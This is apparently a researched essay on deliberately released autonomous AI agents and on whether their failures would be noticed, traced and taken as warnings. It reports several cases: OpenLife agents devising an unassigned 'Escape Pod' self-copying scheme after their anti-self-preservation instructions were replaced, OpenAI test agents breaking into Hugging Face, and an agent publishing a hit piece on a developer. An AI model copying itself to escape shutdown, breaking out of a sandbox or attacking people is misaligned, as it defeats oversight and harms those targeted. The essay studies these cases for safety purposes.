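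### OpenLife

The best measurements come from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a study in Japan. It started six agents from late March 2026, gave each one $600 and assigned them no task. An agent that ran out of money would stop. Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one on the small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B. The published record covers about twelve weeks.

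The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw. The standard version includes a few lines of text instructing the agent that it has no goals of its own and must not seek to preserve or copy itself. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can delete these lines. Masumori and colleagues replaced them with a description of the agent as artificial life. Afterwards the agents did much more without prompting, although other changes to the system may have contributed.

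These agents had far more help than most released agents would get. The researchers opened accounts for them, repaired faults and added tools that the agents asked for. An agent that couldn't support itself even with this help would probably have done worse alone. The researchers also monitored the agents and could halt any of them, so the experiment was less reckless than a typical deliberate release.

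None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before its money ran out. The first, sami, initially woke every five minutes, found nothing to do and went back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. It reported that after seven days it had written 32 articles, earned nothing and had $499 left (sami openlife, 2026, *Week 1*). GitHub, the code-sharing site, had banned its account, probably for behaving like a bot.

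At that rate, $600 lasts about six weeks. On 9 May, six weeks after sami started, the researchers began paying the agents a basic income of $15 a day to keep them running. In mid-June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, which was the first money any of the agents had earned by itself and less than 1% of what sami had started with.

Masumori and colleagues give two explanations. One is that websites keep agents out by requiring a phone number or a test that proves the visitor is human, and by blocking accounts that post like machines. The other is that models are competent at solving problems people give them but much worse at finding problems worth solving, which an agent left to itself has to do.

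The agents did little harm. One of them, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to escape control or grab resources, though they warn that such a closely monitored experiment does not guarantee safety. The agents did, however, design a scheme they called Escape Pod, which no researcher had assigned them. If the group agreed that a member's server had failed, an encrypted copy of that member could move to another machine.

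Later claims about sami went beyond the evidence. Until at least mid-June, the researchers were continuously helping the agents, and their allowance kept them running. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a story from X that the researchers had walked away, five agents had shut down and sami was supporting itself. Sami's income could have grown over the summer, but Enterprise DNA cautioned that the story came from a single thread.

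People have kept releasing agents since. Sean Bonner's September newsletter, *The Crowd 318* (2026), mentions a man who bought a domain, set up hosting and gave both to an agent to use as it liked. The agent soon built a social network for other agents.

### How much stronger released agents have become

In three years, released agents went from a few web searches and two tweets to twelve weeks of writing, programming and publishing. Their ability to survive alone has improved much less. The best-measured agents of 2026 earned almost nothing, and their makers could stop them at any time. Over roughly the same three years, the time horizon of the best models on well-defined software tasks grew about 180-fold, so skill at these tasks has so far been a poor predictor of independence.

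That gap could close quickly. Income doesn't rise smoothly with ability, because a customer pays nothing for a nearly finished job. Qu and colleagues cite a test on freelance projects in which one of the best agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. An agent just short of that standard on many kinds of work would earn very little, but a modest improvement could let it earn a lot.

One agent reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Some newer systems cost around a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would just about break even, as long as the platform kept paying it.

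Changes outside the models could matter as much. If more sites accept payments and sign-ups from agents, the same agent could earn more. Copying also doesn't require a clever model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, from September 2026, describes file-sharing servers that buy their own hosting and start new copies, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent. The project tested the software on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, ahead of a full live launch. A launcher could attach a language model to software like this, so that the model would only have to make money.

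The measured cases are also becoming outdated. OpenLife's models date from early 2026, and if time horizons have kept growing at their recent pace, those of the best models in December are about four times as long. Some stronger agents were already running by July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. As Ball points out in Hyperdimensional, those agents did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on. Nobody had asked them to, but someone who releases an agent could instruct it to do so.

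The record supports the first link up to the middle of 2026, but less firmly after that. The table lists the main cases.

| Case | Purpose | The most it managed | Bearing on the first link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan bots, 2022 | Prank | 30,000 posts in two days | A forerunner, with no goal or tools |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Harm, at least in name | Web searches and two tweets | Extremely weak |
| Spore.fun, 2024–25 | Independence | One agent funded for nearly five months | Weak: speculators paid for it, and its makers could stop it |
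| OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2025–26 | Everyday use | 1.5 million registered agents in under a week | Only a partial fit, because owners paid and kept control |
| Automaton, 2026 | Independence | About ten days of running, by one agent's own account | Probably weak: its maker paid for much of the computing |
| OpenLife, 2026 | Independence | Twelve weeks of varied work and $5 of income | Far more able than ChaosGPT, but still dependent on an allowance |

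## Whether failures would be seen and traced to an AI agent

Somebody publicised each of the releases on record. ChaosGPT's maker posted a video, Automaton's creator gave interviews, and the OpenLife researchers published a study. If someone had released an agent without publicity and nobody had noticed it fail, it would not be on the list. For the second link to hold, people must notice the failures and recognise them as the work of an AI agent, and they may fail to do either.

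### How a failed release comes to light

A failed release can become public in four ways. The launcher may advertise it, a victim may complain, the company hosting the model may notice it, or an investigator may reconstruct the events.

Performance artists and people selling a cryptocurrency want an audience, so they publish evidence of what their agents do. Criminals and hostile states don't want an audience, and their agents' failures are easy to miss. If a fraudster's agent gets stuck in a loop or runs out of credit before it reaches anyone, there is no victim to report it. This is a problem for the early-warning argument, which depends most on people seeing the early failures of agents released with bad intentions.

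Providers catch some malicious users. Anthropic detected and disrupted a campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty targets. The group was using the agent as a tool, so this wasn't a deliberate release, but a provider could catch a released agent with the same kind of monitoring. If the launcher runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can monitor the agent.

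This could skew the public's picture of released agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that show-offs and criminals each make ten releases, and that nine of the show-offs' releases become public but only two of the criminals' do. Criminals would then be responsible for half of all releases but only two of the eleven that become public, so most of what the public learns would come from the harmless ones. The skew is smaller for successful crimes, since an agent that does serious damage leaves victims.

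### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a victim who complains loudly may not find out exactly what happened. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun wrote a derogatory post about a software developer. The developer writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's owner eventually came forward, but anonymously. The owner called the agent a social experiment and claimed to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words. The owner had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

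By then the developer had the agent's posts, its public activity on GitHub and what the owner presented as its instructions. He still put the chance that the agent had written the post on its own at 75%. He saw a 20% chance that the owner had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. But the owner could have invented the instructions, and nobody else had a log of what the owner told the agent.

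For the second link, 95% confidence that an agent was involved is enough. The remaining doubt is whether a person ordered the attack, which determines whether people learn from the case about malicious owners or careless ones.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders struggle to trace an agent to its owner because no single party has all the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose account it was using. The company that hosts the model has logs for each account but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped a break-in by OpenAI's test agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had already announced that the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated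 actions, matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting. So it recognised an agent but didn't know whose it was. An agent deliberately released by a criminal could have looked much the same.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's owner. Someone with the authority to investigate plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to its model, and the model's provider searches a short stretch of its logs to find the account. Because some owners will filter out odd phrases, the investigator can instead hide the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's particular mix of subject and layout. Both versions worked well in tests on real agents. But the method depends on the provider's help, and it can't trace an agent whose owner also runs the model.

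Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigators can trace a single incident if they have enough time, but they worry about the number of incidents. This problem is less serious for the early-warning argument than for the police, because the argument requires only one well-explained failure.

### People posing as agents

On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, people made the opposite mistake and attributed human work to machines. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared a post that called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the bots. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026). *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes a check of three widely shared screenshots on the same theme. Two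 were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an account belonged to an AI, and that anyone could publish an "agent" post with a simple web request. The number of agents was just as unreliable. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those accounts, his test produced two-thirds of the agents and the average is misleading.

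Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity came from agents acting alone. The heartbeat timer normally woke agents every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should have posted at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the average gap is four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives 0.25, which suggests a timer, while a standard deviation of six hours gives 1.5, which suggests that a person kept stepping in.

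Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, including the lobster religion and the manifestos against humanity. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. After a security breach took the site offline for about two days, owners had to log their agents in again, and the share of posts attacking humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06%.

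The timing test is crude because an owner can put an agent on a strict timer and still dictate what it writes, while an agent acting alone may post irregularly if its computer keeps crashing. Accounts that posted irregularly were no more likely to show Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. Li also contradicts an earlier claim about which accounts return first after the shutdown, writing in one passage that human-run accounts do because somebody has to log them in, and in another that autonomous accounts do because they need no help. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the evidence for the individual fakes is much stronger.

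Owners on Moltbook could also deny responsibility for their agents' behaviour. Joel Finkelstein, who directs the Network Contagion Research Institute, warned in Axios' *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready* that people can plant behaviour in agents, let it spread and then blame the system. A program described in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) matched posts to accounts by writing style and was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% for human users of Reddit. But identifying the account may reveal nothing about the person who gave the instructions.

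### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, depends on volunteers and press reports. It had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The MJ Rathbun case is now incident 1373, and its entry includes the victim's blog post, filed as *Report 6894* (2026). The case would probably have no entry if neither the person who launched the agent nor the victim had written about it.

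A count of such reports combines several quantities:

reports = agents in use × harmful incidents per agent × chance that someone reports an incident

If journalists lose interest and the last factor halves, the count halves as well, although the agents are no safer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat the problem as epidemiologists treat patchy data on a disease. Instead of relying on the raw count, they ask experts to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached:

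1. No evidenced occurrence, which means only that nobody has recorded a case.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, when incidents grow faster than use of the technology and nothing is yet containing them.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, when incidents settle at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated, when they continue at a lower rate and do less harm.
6. Rare and mitigated.

Abraham and colleagues tested the database on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. In more than half the months, the database had no incidents even though companies reported collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the researchers worked out the phase separately from each source, the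 results matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is unsurprising, since the database also covers other states and Teslas with a human driver in charge.

A raw count of incidents can show a rise late, as it did with deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings made with AI. The database had almost no deepfake incidents through 2022, then a surge in 2023. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted for public attention and the availability of the tools, the break in the trend came in March 2022, about a year earlier. They measured availability only roughly, by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. Still, a year's delay would weaken the early-warning argument, because all ten failures in the illustrative example happen within two and a half years.

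### Which incidents would raise an alarm

Somebody also has to decide that an incident is serious enough to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for this, drawn from fields such as public health and finance. An assessor checks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the incident, as they may for military systems. A few events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control, trigger an alarm without proof of harm. The other criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, permanent damage, and near misses.

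Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, and "alert" means they should share information or offer help.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that fed disinformation into AI training data |
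| Alert | Moltbook's exposed database; the MJ Rathbun post |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

Both cases involving loosely supervised agents were classified as alerts. That seems about right for a near miss, and it would help the early-warning argument if governments used these criteria. But Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI rules require anyone to report near misses. The EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models, SB 53, mostly apply only after confirmed harm, which a failed release may never cause.

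Both laws also treat incidents one at a time, so a dozen weak releases would never become reportable together. The proposed criteria would let an assessor group incidents with a shared cause, as EU financial firms already must with their computer failures. However, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category on the severity scales, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Another team might also have scored the ten incidents differently, since many of the steps require judgement.

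Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the scheme because assessors can rarely establish it early on and because a dangerous outbreak needs the same response whether or not somebody started it on purpose. That makes sense in an emergency, but it would obscure deliberate releases even if governments adopted the whole scheme. Anyone studying failed releases needs to know whether more people are trying, and they can't learn that from a record that omits intent.

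### Who has to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes the law as covering companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using at least 10^26 calculations. In an analysis by the California State Assembly, the duty to report incidents covers any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. On either reading, the law does not require a person who downloads a model and releases an agent to report anything.

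California's *SB 53* misses many incidents even among developers. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, though a model dangerously deceiving its developer outside a test also counts. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law also didn't cover an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. That incident came to light only months later, when Reuters linked the agents to OpenAI. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents to the state, but the same narrow definition applies. Reports don't automatically become public.

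The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 send some of these reports to the EU's central AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. An individual can count as a provider, but the high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that somebody releases to earn its own living would probably fall outside them.

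The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Where duties exist, they fall on developers. This makes sense because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to reveal it. But when someone launches an agent using a downloaded model, that person may be the only one who sees the danger coming.

Reporting rules for victims could fill part of this gap. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and EU financial firms must report major computer incidents. These rules apply whoever the attacker is, so they would cover an attack by one person's agent running on a downloaded model. But a company can report stolen customer records without mentioning an AI agent, and it may not know that one was involved.

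## Why a failed release may be taken for a harmless stunt

Even if a weak agent fails in public and everyone agrees that an AI was responsible, the third link holds only if people take the failure as a sign of worse to come. They may just find it funny, and Gwern thinks they usually will. A failure that hurts nobody tends to look silly, and people who laugh at a weak agent are unlikely to prepare for a stronger one.

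### Why weak agents amuse people

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern compares an early AI failure to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh because the child can't do it, and because nearly all children grow into people who wouldn't want to. The threat is much less funny to parents whose child has a severe developmental disorder and may one day be a large, strong adult with a toddler's self-control. People laugh at an AI agent because it is weak, but its successors will be stronger, and no process like human development ensures that they will also behave better.

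Gwern's main example is Sydney, an unruly persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Users knew it could do neither, so they turned the threats into memes and set them to music, while Microsoft patched the behaviour like any other bug. In August 2024 Marc Andreessen, the investor who gave Truth Terminal its Bitcoin, posted "FREE SYDNEY". Sydney was a product rather than a released agent, so the example shows only how people react to threats from a machine that can't carry them out.

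Gwern also points to industrial accidents, where investigators nearly always find earlier warnings that people ignored. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) notes, investigators look for near misses after an accident, but nobody catalogues the ones that led to nothing. An exploded tank's history of close calls is damning only if the tanks that didn't explode had fewer. Some of the people who ignored the warnings may have been acting reasonably at the time.

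Gwern goes too far in claiming that a warning shot will look amateurish by definition. The definition requires only that nothing terrible happened, and such an event can still be frightening. In the Three Mile Island crisis of 1979, which Sandman worked on, very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The nuclear industry took this as proof that its plants were safe, but the accident was so vivid that the public saw it as serious. Few people found the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 funny either.

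Gwern's objection is therefore strongest against pranks by weak agents, which are the releases most likely to come first. This creates a tension in the early-warning argument, which depends on early agents being weak (its first link) and on their failures being alarming (its third).

### How people received ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT is the best test of Gwern's prediction, because its maker told it to destroy humanity and it only managed to post two tweets. Futurism found the failure "refreshing" and even a little gratifying, and ended its article with "Better luck next time, kid." Gwern describes almost exactly this reaction, including the comparison to a child. But Futurism also considered the experiment a real cause for worry, mostly because of the motives of the humans behind it.

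People who discussed AI risk online that April were just as divided. One commenter thought that showing how easily someone could build such an agent, while the models were still too weak to succeed, might greatly increase public concern. Another reported feeling the danger emotionally for the first time. A third complained about a new joke in which people tell an AI to hurt them and then make fun of how it fails. A fourth predicted that every late-night comedian would mock a politician who called for a ban.

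ChaosGPT's failure reassured at least one commenter, who had expected it to wander around its goal without getting anywhere and found that it did even worse. The commenter took this as some evidence that nobody would get far by connecting language models into agents, but also admitted that it was remarkable for the program to plan at all and that its successors might plan far better within five years. The prediction about successors has proved more accurate. By early 2026, a model in a loop with some tools could do software tasks that take an expert many hours.

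A handful of comments and one article can't measure public opinion, and the commenters followed AI far more closely than most people do. But the comments and article support Gwern's more basic point that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. People who had seen the same agent fail were amused, alarmed or relieved, depending largely on what they already believed.

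### "Somebody told it to"

People can also dismiss a deliberate release more easily than an escape. An agent that breaks out of a test without being told to teaches people something about how AI behaves, but if someone orders an agent to destroy humanity and it tries, skeptics can reply that it only did as it was told. Gwern expected a similar reply about Sydney, because newer models may need so much prompting to bring the persona out that everyone will accuse the user of creating it.

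This discount is partly fair. A release like ChaosGPT could shed light on three questions:

- Will people give an agent orders like these?
- Can the agent carry them out?
- Would an AI do such things unasked?

ChaosGPT settled the first question and gave some evidence on the second, but almost none on the third. Even its attempt to trick another agent is weak evidence, because its maker had listed manipulating people among its goals.

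However, the third question matters only to someone who fears that AI will turn against its owners. The larger danger that a failed release might warn of is that someone will deliberately release a stronger agent. This requires only a person willing to give the order and an agent able to carry it out. Samuel Hammond made this point in 2023 with his story of the jilted man whose bot never disobeys him. Anyone who dismisses ChaosGPT because somebody told it to do what it did overlooks the danger from reckless people.

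A released agent that goes beyond its instructions can provide some evidence about unasked behaviour. OpenLife's agents, for instance, designed their Escape Pod scheme without any researcher assigning it. But their instructions described them as artificial life, so a sceptic could argue that the description led to the scheme. To answer the sceptic, someone would have to run the same agents without that description and see whether they still planned an escape. A prankster is unlikely to make this comparison or to keep the records that others would need to make it.

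Discounting a failed release also affects whom people blame. After ChaosGPT, one commenter wanted its maker prosecuted. Another thought existing law probably covered the case, since someone who rolls a boulder down a hill is guilty of manslaughter if it kills a person and may be guilty of reckless endangerment if it doesn't.

Blaming the person who released the agent is reasonable, but people may then lose interest once that person is punished, even though everyone else still has access to the same models. When an agent escapes, nobody has released it as a prank, so people are more likely to ask how the company built and guarded its agents.

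### What one failure should change

People who are not alarmed by a failed release may be reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a failure should change their beliefs.

Imagine someone who thinks there is a 0.2 chance that later releases will be dangerous. This person then learns that an early release has failed. Early agents are so weak that they nearly always fail, whatever later ones will be like. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.99 if later releases will be dangerous and 1 if they won't. The person's new belief should be

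(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.198

The failure is slightly reassuring, but it hardly changes the estimate. Ten independent failures of this kind would lower it only to about 0.18. The commenter who found comfort in ChaosGPT's failure therefore read too much into it, as would anyone who took the failure alone as proof that worse was coming.

Now suppose that the agent pays its own costs for a month before it fails. Assume that this has a 0.3 chance of happening if later releases will be dangerous and a 0.1 chance if they won't. The new belief is

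(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.43

The person's estimate has more than doubled, although both agents count as failed releases. A month of self-support raises the estimate because it is three times as likely in the dangerous case as in the other. Only this ratio matters, so chances of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same answer. If the chances were 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would rise only to about 0.27.

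So it matters how an agent supported itself. The original Spore.fun agent easily passed the one-month test, but it lived on money from speculators, who might have funded a much simpler program just as generously. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence that later agents will be dangerous. If an agent lived for a month by selling useful work to strangers, that would be much stronger evidence.

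A test like this can also reassure people. If the agent doesn't last the month, the estimate should fall from 0.2 to about 0.16. People learn almost nothing from hearing only that an agent failed, because nearly all of them do. It is more informative to ask how far the agent got, whether or not it got far.

Comparing releases gives the best evidence. ChaosGPT and OpenLife's agents both fell short, but the progress between them is a reason to expect the next attempt to get further.

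A news story about one failure won't show that progress. Somebody has to record how long each agent ran, what it earned and how much help it had, and compare the results. Otherwise, people hear about one failure at a time and have little reason to change their minds.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have tested what people actually conclude from near misses, as opposed to what they should conclude under Bayes' rule. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, didn't.

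Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn little from near misses because managers judge them as successes. They had students manage a simulated operation day by day, using estimates of the damage to a vehicle's wheels, and paid them according to their results. All the students saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss.

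Studies of hurricanes and floods had similar results. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) ran two studies with members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. In the first, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, those who had had a near miss chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. In the second, participants who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane. The specialists reacted the same way as the public. The storms were imagined, and people might be more careful if a real one were coming.

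How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this in three settings: evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern was similar across levels of expertise.

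A reader of *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, a rubber seal had burned partly through. NASA could have concluded that it was operating outside safe limits, but the prevailing view was that the flights had been safe because the seal hadn't burned all the way through.

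Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that a near miss mainly changes how dangerous an event feels, while people's estimates of its likelihood stay much the same. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who read about a harmless near miss became generally more optimistic, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. Their appetite for risk didn't change. If failed releases have the same effect, people could accept every figure in a report on released agents and still feel safer after reading about a failed release.

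It is less clear how much good wording can achieve. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people take more precautions when a near miss is described as a disaster that "almost happened", but they may have meant more than after a near miss described reassuringly. Sandman reads their research as showing that an alarming near miss leaves people about as cautious as if they had heard nothing. If he is right, careful wording can stop a failed release from making people complacent, but it can't make them more worried than if the release had never happened, which the early-warning argument requires.

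These experiments also don't fully apply to released agents. ChaosGPT wasn't a near miss in Dillon's sense, because it wasn't luck that kept humanity safe. Saying that ChaosGPT "almost" destroyed the world would be false, so anyone who wants to warn people honestly can't use the wording that works best. They could instead explain that the agent failed because it was weak and that later agents will be stronger, but the experiments on wording don't show how people would respond to that message.

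Failed terrorist attacks are a closer match, since somebody intended the harm. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments and found that people judge how close an attack came to succeeding by comparing it with other attempts they know about. People with different knowledge can therefore judge the same attack differently, and those who know of no other attempts struggle to judge it. Most people who hear about a released agent probably know of no others to compare it with. CREATE's research summary *Individuals’ Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time* adds that participants largely discounted a near-miss attack and the possibility that only luck had prevented casualties.

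### Specialists and newcomers

Ridicule in the press may not matter much if the people who build defences take failures seriously. Sandman thinks safety professionals usually do, because they already know roughly how many near misses a dangerous practice causes for each accident. If that number is small, every extra near miss is a warning. Most people don't know the number, so when they see hundreds of near misses and no accident, they reasonably conclude that accidents are rare. Sandman hadn't found a study that tested this explanation.

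Nobody knows how many deliberate releases of AI agents would fail for each one that caused a catastrophe, because none has caused one yet. The ratio would also change as agents improved, so a hundred failures by weak agents are poor evidence about a strong one. They differ in this way from a hundred near-explosions of the same tank, which are useful evidence about that tank.

The insurance study showed that expertise in risk isn't enough to protect people from false reassurance either. But AI specialists are better placed than the public to learn from a laughable failure if the launcher or the model's provider lets them see the records, because they can examine how far the agent got and compare it with earlier agents.

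A demonstration can also persuade people who had never imagined the threat. One of the commenters in April 2023 had been worrying about complicated scenarios in which an AI secretly deceives its makers. ChaosGPT made this person realise that someone could simply take a much stronger model, spend ten minutes setting it up and tell it to destroy the world. Another commenter replied that researchers had long expected people to build agents from language models, but accepted that some researchers hadn't thought of people running something like ChaosGPT.

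ChaosGPT was incompetent, but its launch still showed that someone would order an AI agent to destroy humanity. Anyone who had put the chance of this at one in ten could correct their estimate from the launch alone. Even people who laughed at the agent could learn this from it, though they would learn little from a second, equally feeble ChaosGPT because they would already know that someone would give the order.

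Sandman says that to make a near miss work as a warning, people should first prove that the practice causes real accidents fairly often, then stress how lucky everyone was. Neither step suits the releases so far, which caused no catastrophe and mostly failed because the agents were too weak. Showing how much further each agent got than the one before would be a better way to raise the alarm.

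## Whether people get used to failed releases

People may take the first failed releases seriously but lose interest later. If an agent causes a scare and nothing terrible happens, the next scare is likely to be smaller, and by the tenth most people may barely react. This weakening of a reaction as similar events recur is called habituation. It differs from the response of people who laughed at ChaosGPT, because they were never alarmed by it.

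In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern describes how Sydney's threats stopped being news. By mid-2024, people could bring out the Sydney persona in a new Meta model by using the name. Gwern imagines that the typical response was boredom, because people expected a model trained on web text to know about Sydney.

If Gwern is right, a long run of early failures could do harm. According to the early-warning argument, each extra failure is another chance to learn, but after ten trivial failures, people might stop paying attention before a serious one happens.

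### Warnings that come to nothing

When someone warns that a failed release is a sign of catastrophe and no catastrophe happens, the warning is a false alarm, even though the agent's failure was real. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the 1980s by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

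Tornado warnings are a good test outside the laboratory because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across regions with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. However, casualty figures don't show who ignored a warning.

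For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents of 17 places within a month of an event, usually a real tornado. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The published coefficients imply that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of doing anything, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

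The residents didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's estimates of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they acted. Only about one in nine of the households contacted took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

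A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. Neither the false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they took shelter, and the paper concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". But the average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 88%, and nearly a third of the participants lived where every recent warning had been false. The study could therefore have missed a difference between a fairly reliable warning system and a poor one.

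Experiments that control the number of false alarms have found a real but modest effect on trust and compliance. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students decided before each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000 (Insurance Journal, *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015). It therefore made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, so even good advice produced many false alarms (29 out of 45 recommendations to salt, or 64%). When the share rose to 68%, the students trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less. Lowering the share slightly below 64% made no significant difference.

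The same arithmetic applies to released agents. If a precaution costs a fifth as much as the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of damage is just over one in five. But people who follow that rule near the threshold will see almost four false alarms for every real one, and may stop listening even though the advice was sound.

The strongest evidence of habituation comes from air-raid alerts in Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first when an alert sounded, but by the summer they moved much less.

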